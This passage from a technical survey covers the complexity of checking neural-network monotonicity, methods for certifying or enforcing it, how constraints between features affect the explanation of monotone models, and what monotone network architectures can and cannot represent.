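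Plots that vary one feature at a time can miss the effect of changing features together. Suppose a model has two yes/no features and outputs 2 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three inputs. Starting from (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both plots are flat, but lowering both features raises the output to 2. To check monotonicity one feature at a time, we would have to repeat the plots for every setting of the other features.

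### How hard it is to check monotonicity

Checking monotonicity is coNP-complete for several kinds of network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies a general kind of monotonicity rule, which uses a matrix A to define the order on inputs. For a network N with a numerical output i, the rule is

Ax ≤ Ay implies N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ for all inputs x and y.

If A is the identity matrix, this is ordinary monotonicity in every feature. A related version for classifiers requires the network to predict class i at y whenever it predicts class i at x and Ax ≤ Ay. Wurm proves that checking monotonicity rules is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and for Boolean networks, whose units are step functions and whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

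A fast way to check whether a Boolean network is monotone would also let us decide whether any logical formula is satisfiable. We first evaluate the formula with every variable set to 1. If it is true, the formula is satisfiable. If it is false, we translate the formula into a network and check whether the network is monotone. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network always outputs 0, so it is monotone. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs 1 for some input but 0 when every input is 1, so it is not monotone.

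For ReLU networks, the 2025 proof builds a network that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when a formula is unsatisfiable. This is enough if A is the zero matrix, since the rule then requires a constant output, but it does not settle the usual order. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives an explicit construction for the usual order. The problem is to decide whether raising a given feature alone can ever lower one of the network's outputs when the inputs must satisfy given linear constraints.

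The construction starts with a ReLU network g(z) whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere, and otherwise it reaches 1 at some input. We add a feature t between 0 and 1 and define

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is 0 everywhere, then M is also 0 everywhere, so it is monotone. If g(z) = 1 for some z, then raising t from 0 to 1 lowers M from 1 to 0. M is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The same network shows that checking monotonicity in all the features together is hard, because whenever M is monotone in t, it is constant and so monotone in every feature.

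The problem is in coNP because a violation has a short certificate, which lists the ReLU units that are active at each of the two inputs. Sälzer and Lange use a similar certificate. Wurm proves membership in coNP for all piecewise linear activations with rational coefficients, including step functions.

This argument does not carry over to smooth activations. Wurm remarks that checking monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard when the activations are non-linear polynomials or the usual sigmoid-shaped functions. ∀ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities holds for all real numbers. It contains coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Wurm sees this hardness as the reason that published monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are not guaranteed to reach an answer.

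Monotonicity is much easier to check in ordered decision diagrams, and Shih and colleagues cite a quadratic-time check. A simple way to achieve this bound is to compare the branches of each node. Each node tests one binary feature and has a branch for 0 and a branch for 1. The classifier is monotone if, at every node, the branch for 1 accepts every input that the branch for 0 accepts. Comparing two branches requires comparing their own branches in turn, so a diagram with s nodes has at most s² pairs to compare. Checking monotonicity is generally difficult for Bayesian network classifiers, and converting one into a diagram is itself NP-hard.

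### What evaluations alone can show

If we can only run a model, proving that it is monotone can require testing almost every input. Suppose a model with n yes/no features has output 0 on every input we have tried. If we have not tried some input other than the highest one (all features set to yes), the model might output 1 there and 0 on the highest input, which would violate monotonicity. Proving monotonicity therefore takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 evaluations for a model that always outputs 0. With real-valued features, no finite number is enough, because the output could dip between the inputs we have tried.

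Property testing gives a weaker guarantee but needs far fewer evaluations. A model with yes/no features and outputs is ε-far from monotone if every monotone model disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of all 2ⁿ inputs. A tester must accept any monotone model and reject any ε-far model, each with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject a model that is neither monotone nor ε-far. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer.

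For a fixed ε, the best known tester needs about √n evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many features require only about ten times as many evaluations. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no tester can do much better. For every constant c > 0, there is an ε for which the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as n^(1/2 − c), even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The previous lower bound was about n^(1/3).

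Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler construction from 2016. It divides at least a fixed fraction of the typical inputs into many regions, and the output in each region depends on one secret feature. The output rises with that feature in one version of the construction and falls in the other. To tell the versions apart, a tester must compare two inputs from the same region that differ in the secret feature. But changing many more than √n features at random usually moves the input out of its region, so each comparison is unlikely to include the secret one. A tester can still succeed with about n^(1/4) evaluations by first finding features it can change without leaving the region. Chen and colleagues nest the regions in several levels to prevent this.

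The problem remains hard without the restriction to yes/no features. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) $n^{1/2}$ non-adaptive queries* (2014) reports that lower bounds for yes/no features carry over to features with any number of ordered values, with only a logarithmic loss.

A property tester can reveal that a model is badly non-monotone, but passing it does not guarantee that the corner test gives the right answer for any particular explanation. Suppose ε is 1% and an explanation fixes seven yes/no features. The inputs that agree with it make up 1/128 of all inputs, or about 0.8%. A model can violate monotonicity throughout those inputs without being 1%-far from monotone, so the tester may accept it. The 1% threshold also counts all combinations of feature values equally, although real applicants may be concentrated in a tiny part of the input space.

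### Has the hard problem only moved?

One could object that monotonicity only moves the hard problem from explaining a decision to checking that the model is monotone. The sufficiency checks needed to explain a decision of an unrestricted ReLU network are coNP-complete, but so is checking that a trained network is monotone, which is necessary to confirm that the corner test applies.

However, we need to check monotonicity only once per model, while every decision needs its own explanation. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions with a model that has 60 features. If the model is unrestricted, explaining them all with the deletion algorithm takes 6 million sufficiency checks. Testing whether the model is monotone takes 60 checks, one per feature. If it is, the explanations take 12 million ordinary model evaluations, or 12 seconds at a million per second.

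Checking a network for monotonicity brings no benefit if the network fails, though a solver can still try to explain its decisions one at a time. A lender must also repeat the check whenever it retrains the model. A monotonicity check can be harder in practice than a single sufficiency or robustness check. Liu and colleagues point out that monotonicity concerns the whole input domain, while most verification questions about neural networks concern only the neighbourhood of one input.

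The objection is much weaker if the lender can choose the architecture, because a model that is monotone by construction does not need to be checked for monotonicity. Wurm considers both this approach and repairing violations during training reasonable responses to the hardness result. The objection is strongest for an auditor who receives an existing network and cannot change it. If that network is not monotone, no proof can justify using the corner test on it.

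### Certifying a trained network

Liu and colleagues train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is monotone. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Let zᵢ be 1 if hidden unit i is active and 0 otherwise. The slope of the output with respect to feature j is

a₁w₁ⱼz₁ + … + aₘwₘⱼzₘ.

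The network is monotone in feature j if the slope of its output with respect to j is never negative. The method checks this by minimising the slope over all inputs. This is difficult because the units all respond to the same input, so they cannot switch on and off independently.

For example, let f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where x is between 0 and 1. The slope is 2z₁ − z₂, where each z is 1 if its unit is active and 0 otherwise. If the units were independent, the second could be active alone, and the slope would be −1. But the second unit is active only when x is above 0.5, and the first is then active too, so the slope is never negative and the network is monotone.

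Liu and colleagues express this dependence as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear. If unit i's sum can range from lᵢ to uᵢ, where lᵢ is negative and uᵢ is positive, the conditions are

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ).

The first condition requires the sum to be at most 0 when zᵢ = 0, and the second requires it to be at least 0 when zᵢ = 1. A standard solver then finds the smallest slope. It can also stop early and return a lower bound on that slope, which is enough to certify the network as monotone if the bound is not negative.

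If certification fails, they multiply the weight of the penalty for negative slopes by ten and retrain the network. They estimate the penalty at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. They also penalize positive slopes below a small margin, because without the margin the smallest slope always ended up slightly below zero. The guarantee comes only from the final certification, because the penalty covers only sampled inputs.

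This approach can certify networks as monotone even when the signs of their weights don't guarantee it. A path from an input to the output is negative if the product of its weights is negative. In four of the certified networks, between 28% and 43% of the paths were negative, so a check based only on signs would have rejected all four.

The main drawback is solver time. For networks with 100 neurons in the first layer, certification took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. The solver uses one integer variable per hidden unit, and Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 units.

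For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into blocks of two and certify each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network, because a composition of monotone functions is monotone. But a network can be monotone even when its blocks are not, for instance if one block reverses a feature and the next reverses it back. They therefore apply the penalty to every block during training, which makes certification easier but excludes some monotone networks.

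The experiments certified only the features that should be monotone, such as 4 of the 13 in COMPAS and 5 of the 28 in a loan dataset. Such a certificate does not justify a corner test that lets any other feature vary.

### Replacing the model with a monotone envelope

Sivaraman and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and correct its predictions. For a network f that should be monotone in every feature, they define the upper envelope as

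f⁺(x) = the largest value of f(x′) over all inputs x′ ≤ x.

The upper envelope is monotone for any f. If x ≤ y, every input below x is also below y, so the maximum for y is taken over all the inputs used for x and cannot be smaller. The lower envelope is the smallest value of f over all inputs above x, and is monotone for the same reason. If only some features should be monotone, the search varies those features and leaves the rest fixed.

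The search has to change all the monotone features together. Suppose a model with two yes/no features outputs 1 at (0, 0) and 0 everywhere else. If we lower only one feature, the corrected output is 1 at (1, 0), because lowering the first feature leads to (0, 0). But it is still 0 at (1, 1), because lowering either feature alone leads to an input with output 0, so the corrected model is not monotone. Lowering both features together reaches (0, 0) from (1, 1) and corrects the output there to 1.

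The two envelopes can be very different. For the model that refuses only applicants with x within 0.1 of 5, the upper envelope approves everyone, because lower values of x would have led to approval. The lower envelope refuses everyone with x below 5.1, because a higher value would have led to refusal. Sivaraman and colleagues choose the envelope that fits the training data better. The explanations describe the chosen envelope, not the original network, so the lender must also use that envelope to make its decisions.

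The correction had little effect on accuracy in the tests. On the fuel-consumption data, the network's mean squared error was 9.33, and the errors of its envelopes ranged from 9.19 to 9.63. On two classification datasets, accuracy was the same to two decimal places.

The envelope is too complicated to write down in advance, so the method computes it for each prediction with one solver query. This added a few seconds per prediction on the fuel-consumption data, and the time grew with the size of the network. Finding the pair of inputs with the worst violation took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. The solver has less to search when computing an envelope because one input is already given. However, finding the worst violation can take longer than deciding whether any exists, so these times do not directly compare computing an envelope with checking monotonicity.

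The envelope makes the corner test valid but slow, because each evaluation now requires maximising or minimising a ReLU network over a box, which is NP-hard in general. This is why running the classifier took almost all the time in the COMET experiment, which used these envelopes. Explaining a decision with 60 features can take 120 evaluations, or six minutes at three seconds each. Applying a solver directly to the original network would take only one sufficiency check per feature. An envelope is therefore useful for a lender that wants monotone decisions, but it does not make explanations easier to compute.

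Sivaraman and colleagues also improve training by searching for inputs that violate monotonicity relative to each training example and adding them to the data. This reduced the number of test examples with violations by 62% on average but did not guarantee a monotone network.

### When a corner is an impossible input

The corner test can also fail to give the best explanation when the model is monotone but its features depend on each other. For example, nobody can have been employed for more years than they have lived. Suppose every applicant to a lender is at least 18, and the lender approves those who are at least 21 and have been employed for at least 10 years. One approved applicant is 45 and has been employed for 25 years.

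If the deletion algorithm frees the age, the low corner is an 18-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model refuses this impossible applicant, so the algorithm keeps the age. It also keeps the years of employment, because the model refuses a 45-year-old who has never worked. The explanation is {age, employment}. But anyone who has been employed for 25 years must be at least 25 years old, so the years of employment alone guarantee approval.

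Impossible inputs also produce misleading contrastive explanations. In this example, the corner test implies that a lower age alone could have led to refusal, but no possible applicant with 25 years of employment is young enough to be refused for that reason.

Cooper and Marques-Silva therefore define sufficiency relative to a constraint C, which specifies which inputs are possible. A set S is sufficient under C if

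for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The constraint C only removes inputs from consideration, so any set of features that is sufficient without C is also sufficient under it. Ignoring a real constraint can therefore make an explanation longer, but never false. Assuming a constraint that does not hold can make an explanation false, because the model could give a different prediction for an applicant whom the constraint wrongly excludes. Lenders run this risk when they infer constraints from past data, since a combination of feature values that has never occurred may still be possible.

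The deletion algorithm still works under constraints, because adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. For a model with two classes, Cooper and Marques-Silva show that explaining an approval under C is the same as explaining it for a modified model that also approves every impossible input. The modified model may no longer be monotone. In the example, with 19 years of employment, raising the age from 18 to 19 changes an impossible input, which the modified model approves, into a possible one, which it refuses because the applicant is under 21. The two-evaluation test therefore no longer applies directly.

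Constraints can also introduce features into an explanation that the model itself does not use. Cooper and Marques-Silva describe a medicine that doctors may give to anyone who has the flu and is not pregnant. One explanation for why Bob receives it is that he has the flu and is not pregnant. Another is that he has the flu and is a man, since a constraint rules out pregnant men. The second explanation mentions gender although the rule does not. An auditor who takes constraints into account therefore cannot assume that the model uses every feature in an explanation.

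### Constraints that leave explanations tractable

A monotone model remains easy to explain if the constraints leave a single lowest or highest possible input. For two inputs x and y, let min(x, y) take the lower value of each feature and max(x, y) the higher. A constraint is min-closed if min(x, y) satisfies it whenever x and y both do, and max-closed if the same holds for max(x, y).

Suppose an applicant cannot be both a full-time student and a full-time employee. This constraint is min-closed, because taking the lower value of each feature from two allowed inputs never produces an applicant who is both. It is not max-closed, because taking the higher value of each feature from a student and an employee produces an applicant who is both.

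Suppose every applicant must have a passport or a driving licence. This constraint is max-closed, because taking the higher value of each feature from two valid applicants never removes a document. It is not min-closed, because taking the lower values from someone who has only a passport and someone who has only a licence gives an applicant with neither. The requirement that years of employment not exceed age is both min-closed and max-closed.

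For monotone models whose features have finitely many values, Cooper and Marques-Silva show that approvals are tractable to explain under min-closed constraints, and refusals under max-closed ones. A set S of features is enough to explain the approval of an input v if the model approves every possible input that agrees with v on S. If the constraints are min-closed, taking the lowest value of each feature among these inputs gives another possible input, which lies below all the others. Because the model is monotone, if it approves this input, it approves them all. For refusals under max-closed constraints, it is enough to check that the model refuses the highest such input.

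We can find the lowest possible input by starting with every value each free feature could take and repeatedly discarding those that cannot satisfy a constraint, until no more can be discarded. For min-closed constraints, the lowest remaining values together form a possible input. In the employment example, fixing 25 years of employment rules out every age below 25. The lowest possible input is then a 25-year-old with 25 years of employment. The model approves this applicant, so the algorithm drops age and returns {employment}.

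If the constraints are not min-closed, there can be many lowest inputs. Suppose every applicant must have at least one document from each of 30 pairs. If all the documents are free to vary, each way of choosing exactly one document per pair is a lowest input, so there are 2³⁰ of them. A monotone model that approves one of these may still reject others.

### Any formula can become monotone

With arbitrary constraints, knowing that a model is monotone may not help at all. Take the formula that is true when exactly one of a and b is true:

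(a and not b) or (not a and b).

It is not monotone, because making b true when a is already true changes it from true to false. But we can add separate features a′ for "not a" and b′ for "not b", and write

(a and b′) or (a′ and b).

This formula contains no negation, so it is monotone in its four features. It computes the original formula if we require exactly one of a and a′, and exactly one of b and b′, to be 1. We can rewrite any Boolean formula this way by first moving every negation next to a variable. The hardness proofs for listing explanations also treat a variable and its negation as separate features, but they don't require the two to take opposite values.

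When features are tied in this way, checking sufficiency is coNP-hard, and explanation is as hard as it is for unrestricted models. The hardness proof for unrestricted networks also works for the monotone version of the formula, provided that the starting input satisfies the constraint and sufficiency is checked only over inputs that satisfy it.

Monotonicity does not help because it only restricts predictions for comparable inputs. With n pairs, every possible input has exactly n features equal to 1, so changing one possible input into another raises some features and lowers others. No two different possible inputs are therefore comparable, and a monotone model can assign any predictions to them.

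The ordinary corner test is still safe here, but its explanations can be much too long. Suppose a model approves an applicant when at least one feature in each of 30 pairs is 1. The ties ensure that every possible applicant meets this condition, so the empty set is enough to explain an approval. The corner test ignores the ties and returns 30 features, one from each pair.

For approvals, tractability does not in general extend beyond min-closed constraints. Cooper and Marques-Silva cite a result that monotone scores with min-closed constraints form a maximal tractable class for minimisation, so allowing any other constraint would make the general problem intractable unless P = NP. They also prove that, for models whose scores are sums of functions drawn from a fixed finite set, finding an explanation is either possible in polynomial time or NP-hard. This dichotomy requires the set to be closed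 under fixing features and the constraints to be of finitely many types.

Constraints appear to cause similar problems for counterfactual explanations, which propose changes to an input that would alter the prediction. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review the known results and find that these explanations are hard to compute for most models, with monotone classifiers among the exceptions. The set-cover reduction implies that this exception cannot extend to finding the fewest changes unless P = NP. Artelt and colleagues note that few researchers have studied the complexity of requiring the changes to be plausible, but that this requirement also seems to make the computation hard.

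### Categories encoded as separate features

Dependencies of this kind are common because many models use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with one 0/1 feature for each of its values. Exactly one of these new features is 1. For example, an applicant's region might become three features for north, south and west. If there were only two regions, the two features would be a variable and its negation.

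The constraint is neither min-closed nor max-closed. Taking the lower value of each feature from a northern and a southern applicant gives someone with no region, and taking the higher value gives someone from both. The corner test uses these two impossible applicants when it frees the region, so explanations may include the region even if changing it to any real region would make no difference.

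Some categories have a natural order, which allows a better encoding. For education, a model can have separate features for completing secondary school, having a degree, and having a doctorate. If each level requires the one before it, the constraints are both min-closed and max-closed. When the whole category is free, the low corner is an applicant with none of these qualifications and the high corner is an applicant with all three. Both applicants are possible.

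In other cases, one value is always the worst for the applicant, but the others have no natural order. For example, the collateral for a loan might be a car, a house or nothing. The model can leave out the feature for "nothing" and represent it by setting the other two to 0. The constraint is then that at most one of the remaining features is 1. This constraint is min-closed, so approvals are tractable to explain. Refusals can still be hard to explain if there are many such categorical variables, because each has several possible highest values.

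For a category like region, which has neither property, we can treat its one-hot features as a single feature and try every value whenever it is free. The corner test then checks the remaining features for each combination of the free categories' values. Three free categories with five values each have 125 combinations, so each test takes at most 250 evaluations. Ten such categories have almost 10 million combinations, so this method is practical only when few categories are free at once.

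## What monotone functions and monotone networks cannot represent

The corner test requires a monotone model, which can cause three problems. A monotone model cannot represent a function that is not monotone. A particular monotone architecture may also be unable to represent some monotone functions. And some monotone functions that a small unrestricted model can represent need an enormous model if every part of it must be monotone.

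### Functions that are not monotone

Suppose a patient's benefit from a medicine rises from 0 to 10 as the dose goes from 0 to 5, then falls back to 0 as the dose reaches 10. A model that is monotonically non-decreasing in dose cannot predict less benefit at a dose of 10 than at a dose of 5, although the true benefit is 10 at a dose of 5 and 0 at a dose of 10. The model must therefore be wrong by 5 or more for at least one of these doses.

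In general, the best monotone model of a function f has a worst-case error of exactly half the largest drop, where a drop is f(a) − f(b) for some a ≤ b. No monotone model can do better, for the same reason as with the doses. We can achieve this error by taking the upper envelope from the previous section and subtracting half the largest drop. The envelope is at least f and at most f plus the largest drop, so the subtraction leaves an error of at most half that drop in either direction.

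Changing the features can sometimes restore monotonicity. If a dose of 5 is best for everyone, we can replace the dose with its distance from 5. The benefit only falls as this distance grows, so negating the distance gives a monotone model. But if the best dose depends on body weight, so does the distance from it, and explanations can become longer than necessary, as with other dependent features.

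Reversing a feature does not make exclusive-or monotone. Suppose two medicines each work alone but are dangerous together, so the outcome is good only if the patient takes exactly one. Adding the first medicine improves the outcome for a patient who isn't taking the second, but worsens it for one who is. The best monotone classifier gets three of the four cases right, for example by predicting a good outcome whenever the patient takes at least one medicine.

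With more features, the best monotone classifier can be little better than guessing. Parity, which extends exclusive-or to n features, is 1 when an odd number of features are present. If we add the features one at a time, the parity changes at every step, but a monotone classifier's output can change only once. With ten features, the best monotone classifier outputs 1 when at least five are present, and classifies 638 of the 1,024 inputs (62%) correctly. With 100 features, the best possible accuracy is about 54%.

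### How many functions are monotone

A Boolean function gives a yes or a no for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n yes/no features, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. Monotone ones quickly become rare:

| Features | Boolean functions | Monotone Boolean functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 256 | 20 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 168 |
| 5 | About 4.3 billion | 7,581 |
| 9 | About 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | About 2.9 × 10⁴¹ |

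The last column lists the Dedekind numbers, named after Richard Dedekind, who published the first few in 1897. Two groups independently computed the value for nine features in 2023, and nobody knows the exact value for ten.

Reversing features helps most when there are few of them. With two features, it makes eight more functions monotone, so only exclusive-or and its negation remain non-monotone. But n features allow only 2ⁿ combinations of reversals, so reversal can multiply the number of monotone functions by at most 2ⁿ.

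Kleitman and Markowsky proved in 1975 how fast the logarithm of the count grows. If M(n) is the number of monotone functions and C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of n features (rounding down if n is odd), then

C(n, n/2) ≤ log₂ M(n) ≤ (1 + O(log n / n)) · C(n, n/2).

The O term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the ratio of the two bounds approaches 1. To prove the lower bound, let a function output 0 when fewer than half the features are present and 1 when more than half are. We can then choose any output for each input with exactly half the features present, because no two of these inputs are comparable. Every combination of choices gives a different monotone function.

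With 60 features, C(60, 30) is about 10¹⁷, roughly a tenth of 2⁶⁰. Specifying an arbitrary monotone function therefore takes about a tenth as many bits as specifying an arbitrary Boolean function. Monotone functions are a vanishing fraction of all Boolean functions, but there are still too many for most of them to have a compact model of any kind. That fraction doesn't measure how often a monotone model suits a real task, because the functions in real tasks are not drawn at random.

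### What ReLU networks with non-negative weights miss

As we saw in the section on verification, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and non-negative weights is convex as well as monotone. Adding layers does not change this, because the maximum of a convex function and 0 is also convex.

Convexity rules out diminishing returns, as when extra income matters less to a lender the more an applicant already earns. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of √x for x between 0 and 1. Every convex network differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere in that range. If a convex network N stays within c of √x, then by convexity N(1/4) is at most ¾N(0) + ¼N(1), which is at most ¼ + c. But √¼ = ½, so N(1/4) must also be at least ½ − c. These bounds together require c to be at least 1/8.

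Convexity restricts yes/no decisions too. Suppose a lender scores income and savings from 0 to 10 and approves applicants with at least 5 in both. It refuses applicants who score (0, 10) and (10, 0). If a convex model's output is below the approval threshold for both, it is also below the threshold for the applicant halfway between them, who scores (5, 5) and whom the lender approves.

If all the features are yes/no, this problem disappears, because no input lies between two others. We can write any monotone Boolean function as a list of conjunctions and give each conjunction its own ReLU unit. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" is true exactly when

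ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃) ≥ 1.

Monotone ReLU networks cannot compute the maximum of two numbers, even though it is both monotone and convex. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that they cannot even approximate it arbitrarily well. For some constant ε > 0, every such network has an average error greater than ε over inputs between 0 and 1, whatever its size and depth.

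A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot represent the maximum of x₁ and x₂, because raising one feature never reduces the network's slope in any feature. When a ReLU unit is off, all its slopes are zero, and when it is on, they are weighted sums of the slopes in the layer below. With non-negative weights, these sums are never negative, and raising a feature can turn units on but never off. The maximum's slope in x₁, however, drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ rises above x₁.

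The grade classifier from the first section has this problem, because its score is the larger of the weighted sum and the research mark. Raising the other three marks from 0 to 10 adds 10 to the score of a student with a 0 in research, but the same change leaves the score as it was for a student with a 10 in research. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, the change would have to raise the second student's score by at least as much as the first's. Any such network is therefore wrong by at least 2.5 marks in at least one of the four cases, which are these two students before and after the change.

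A single negative weight is enough to compute the maximum, since

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

This network is monotone, but we can no longer tell that from the signs of its weights. Input-convex neural networks, the "ICNNs" in the title of the 2025 paper, allow negative weights on the inputs and can represent every convex function made of finitely many linear pieces, but they are not necessarily monotone.

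Nobody has fully described which functions non-negative ReLU networks can represent. Bakaev and colleagues show that, with three or more features, these networks cannot represent some functions that are monotone, convex and made of finitely many linear pieces, with slopes that never fall.

### Reaching every monotone function with minima, maxima and lookup tables

Other architectures can approximate every continuous monotone function, and a finite construction is enough. Suppose a monotone model N matches a continuous monotone function f at every point of a fine grid. Any input x lies between two nearby grid points, a ≤ x ≤ b, so N(x) and f(x) both lie between f(a) and f(b). If the grid is fine enough, f(a) and f(b) are close together, so N is close to f everywhere.

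The min-max network, which Sill introduced in *Monotonic Networks* (1998), is one of the earliest examples. Its first layer computes linear functions with positive weights and divides them into groups. The network takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum of those maxima. Maxima and minima preserve order, so the network is monotone, and combining them lets it bend both upwards, as a convex function does, and downwards. The lender's rule, which requires the minimum of the income and savings scores to be at least 5, needs two groups with one linear function each.

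Sill's theorem applies to any continuous, bounded monotone function m with bounded partial derivatives, for inputs whose D features range from 0 to 1. For every ε > 0, some min-max network is within ε of m at every input.

The proof assigns one group to each grid point p. The group contains the constant m(p) and, for each feature i, the steep function

γ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + m(p).

If x is at or below p, none of the steep functions exceeds the constant, so the group's maximum is m(p). If some feature of x exceeds that of p by at least one grid step, a large enough γ makes the group's output at least the highest value of m, so the group cannot lower the minimum. The minimum over the remaining groups lies between the values of m at the neighbouring grid points below and above x, which gives the required approximation. The bound on the derivatives is needed only to choose the grid spacing. It excludes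 √x, whose slope is infinite at 0, but the same argument works for any continuous monotone function on this domain.

During training, each example adjusts only the linear function that determines a min-max network's output for that example. A function that doesn't determine the output for any example therefore receives no updates. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2023) reports that training min-max networks often gives unsatisfactory results despite their simplicity.

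A lattice model stores one value for each point of a grid in a lookup table and interpolates between them. The model is monotone if the stored values never decrease as any feature increases. To approximate a continuous monotone function, we can fill the table with the function's values at the grid points. The model then matches the function at those points, and for any ε > 0, a fine enough grid keeps it within ε of the function everywhere.

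With 20 features, a full table needs more than a million entries, even if each feature has only two grid values. Deep lattice networks, which Huang and colleagues used in their relevancy experiments, therefore combine smaller lattices with functions that rescale individual features. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) describes these networks as the most widely used monotone method in practice, but also notes that they are rigid and need many parameters.

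### Networks of threshold units

Another solution is to keep non-negative weights and replace the ReLU with a step function or a sigmoid. *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniëls and Velikova, 2010) proves that such a network, with sigmoids and at most k hidden layers, can approximate any continuous monotone function of k features to within any ε > 0 on a closed, bounded set of inputs.

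With one feature, the network approximates the function with a staircase. Each unit switches on when the function reaches a new level, and its output weight is the height of the step. With two features, we fix a level v and find, for each x₁, the lowest x₂ at which the function reaches v. This threshold falls as x₁ rises, so its negative is a monotone function of x₁ alone, and a staircase can approximate it. Another unit switches on when x₂ is above the threshold, and the output sums these units over many levels. Each additional feature requires another layer, so the depth grows with the number of features.

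Mikulincer and Reichman show that three hidden layers are enough for any number of features. Suppose we have n example inputs with non-negative labels that respect the order, and arrange them from the lowest label to the highest. Their network of step functions works as follows:

1. The first layer compares each feature of the new input with the same feature of each example.
2. The second layer has one unit per example, which switches on if the new input is at least as high as that example in every feature.
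3. The third layer also has one unit per example, which switches on if the second layer has detected that example or any later one.
4. The output adds the increase in label from one example to the next for every third-layer unit that is on.

The network outputs the highest label among the examples at or below the new input. With n examples and d features, it needs dn + 2n neurons and reproduces every example exactly. By the grid argument, networks of this kind can approximate any continuous monotone function on inputs between 0 and 1 to within any ε > 0 at every input.

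A network with nonnegative weights and one hidden layer of step functions cannot represent every monotone function. For example, it cannot output 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) and 1 at (1, 1). Units that are on at (0, 0) are on at all four points, so they only add a constant, which must cancel the output bias. Any other unit that is on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which feature has the larger weight. If the outputs at those two points are 0, these units contribute nothing, so the output at (1, 1) must also be 0.

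Mikulincer and Reichman use the same example without the point (0, 0), and their proof sets the output bias to zero. With a nonzero bias, a network can fit their three points by counting how many of the conditions x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1 hold and subtracting 1. Adding (0, 0) makes the argument work with a bias too. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether two hidden layers are enough.

### Changing the activation or the signs

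Step functions have no useful slope for training, and networks with sigmoids and non-negative weights are hard to train. Runje and Shankaranarayana keep the ReLU in part of each layer and derive two more activations from it. For the ReLU, these are

min(0, z) and max(−1, min(1, z)).

The first new activation, −ReLU(−z), is the ReLU's point reflection and bends downwards instead of upwards. The second is bounded on both sides. Both are non-decreasing, like the ReLU, so a network with non-negative weights stays monotone. On inputs from −1 to 1, for example, x³ bends downwards below zero and upwards above it, and one hidden layer with the new activations can approximate both halves.

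Like Daniëls and Velikova, they prove that a monotone network with at most k layers can approximate any continuous monotone function of k features on a closed, bounded set. The proof uses only the bounded activation, because it approximates a step function when its input weights are very large. In practice, their best networks used mainly unbounded activations and far fewer layers than the theorem allows.

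Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that the bounded activation is unnecessary. An activation saturates on the left if it levels off for very low inputs, as the ReLU does, and on the right if it levels off for very high ones, as min(0, z) does. Using one after the other gives

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − 0.5)),

which rises from 0 to 1 around x = 0 and approaches a step as α grows.

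They prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotone function on any finite set of points, provided its activations are non-decreasing and alternate between the two sides. The first layer separates pairs of points. The second combines these separations into regions that contain a given point but no point later in the order. The third turns the regions into levels of the function, and the output sums the levels, much as in the network of step functions. The grid argument extends the result to continuous functions.

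A consequence is that changing the sign of every weight can turn a very limited architecture into a universal one. A layer with non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, so an even number of such layers gives a monotone network. For a and w at least 0,

−a · ReLU(−wz) = a · min(0, wz),

so two layers with non-positive weights and a ReLU between them behave like two layers with non-negative weights and the ReLU's reflection between them. A network with four layers of non-positive weights and ordinary ReLUs therefore has alternating activations. It can approximate every continuous monotone function, whereas the same network with non-negative weights can compute only convex ones.

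Sartor and colleagues also design a monotone layer with unrestricted weights. If h is an output of the previous layer and σ is the activation, a positive weight w contributes w·σ(h) and a negative one contributes w·σ(−h). Both contributions rise with h, so training can freely change a weight's sign, which determines the side on which the activation levels off. It remains open whether activations that never level off, such as the leaky ReLU, can also give universal monotone networks.

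### Monotone functions that need much larger monotone models

All these theorems guarantee that a network exists, but the network may be far too large to build. Suppose a function's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. The construction of Mikulincer and Reichman then uses

(d + 2)(L√d / ε)ᵈ

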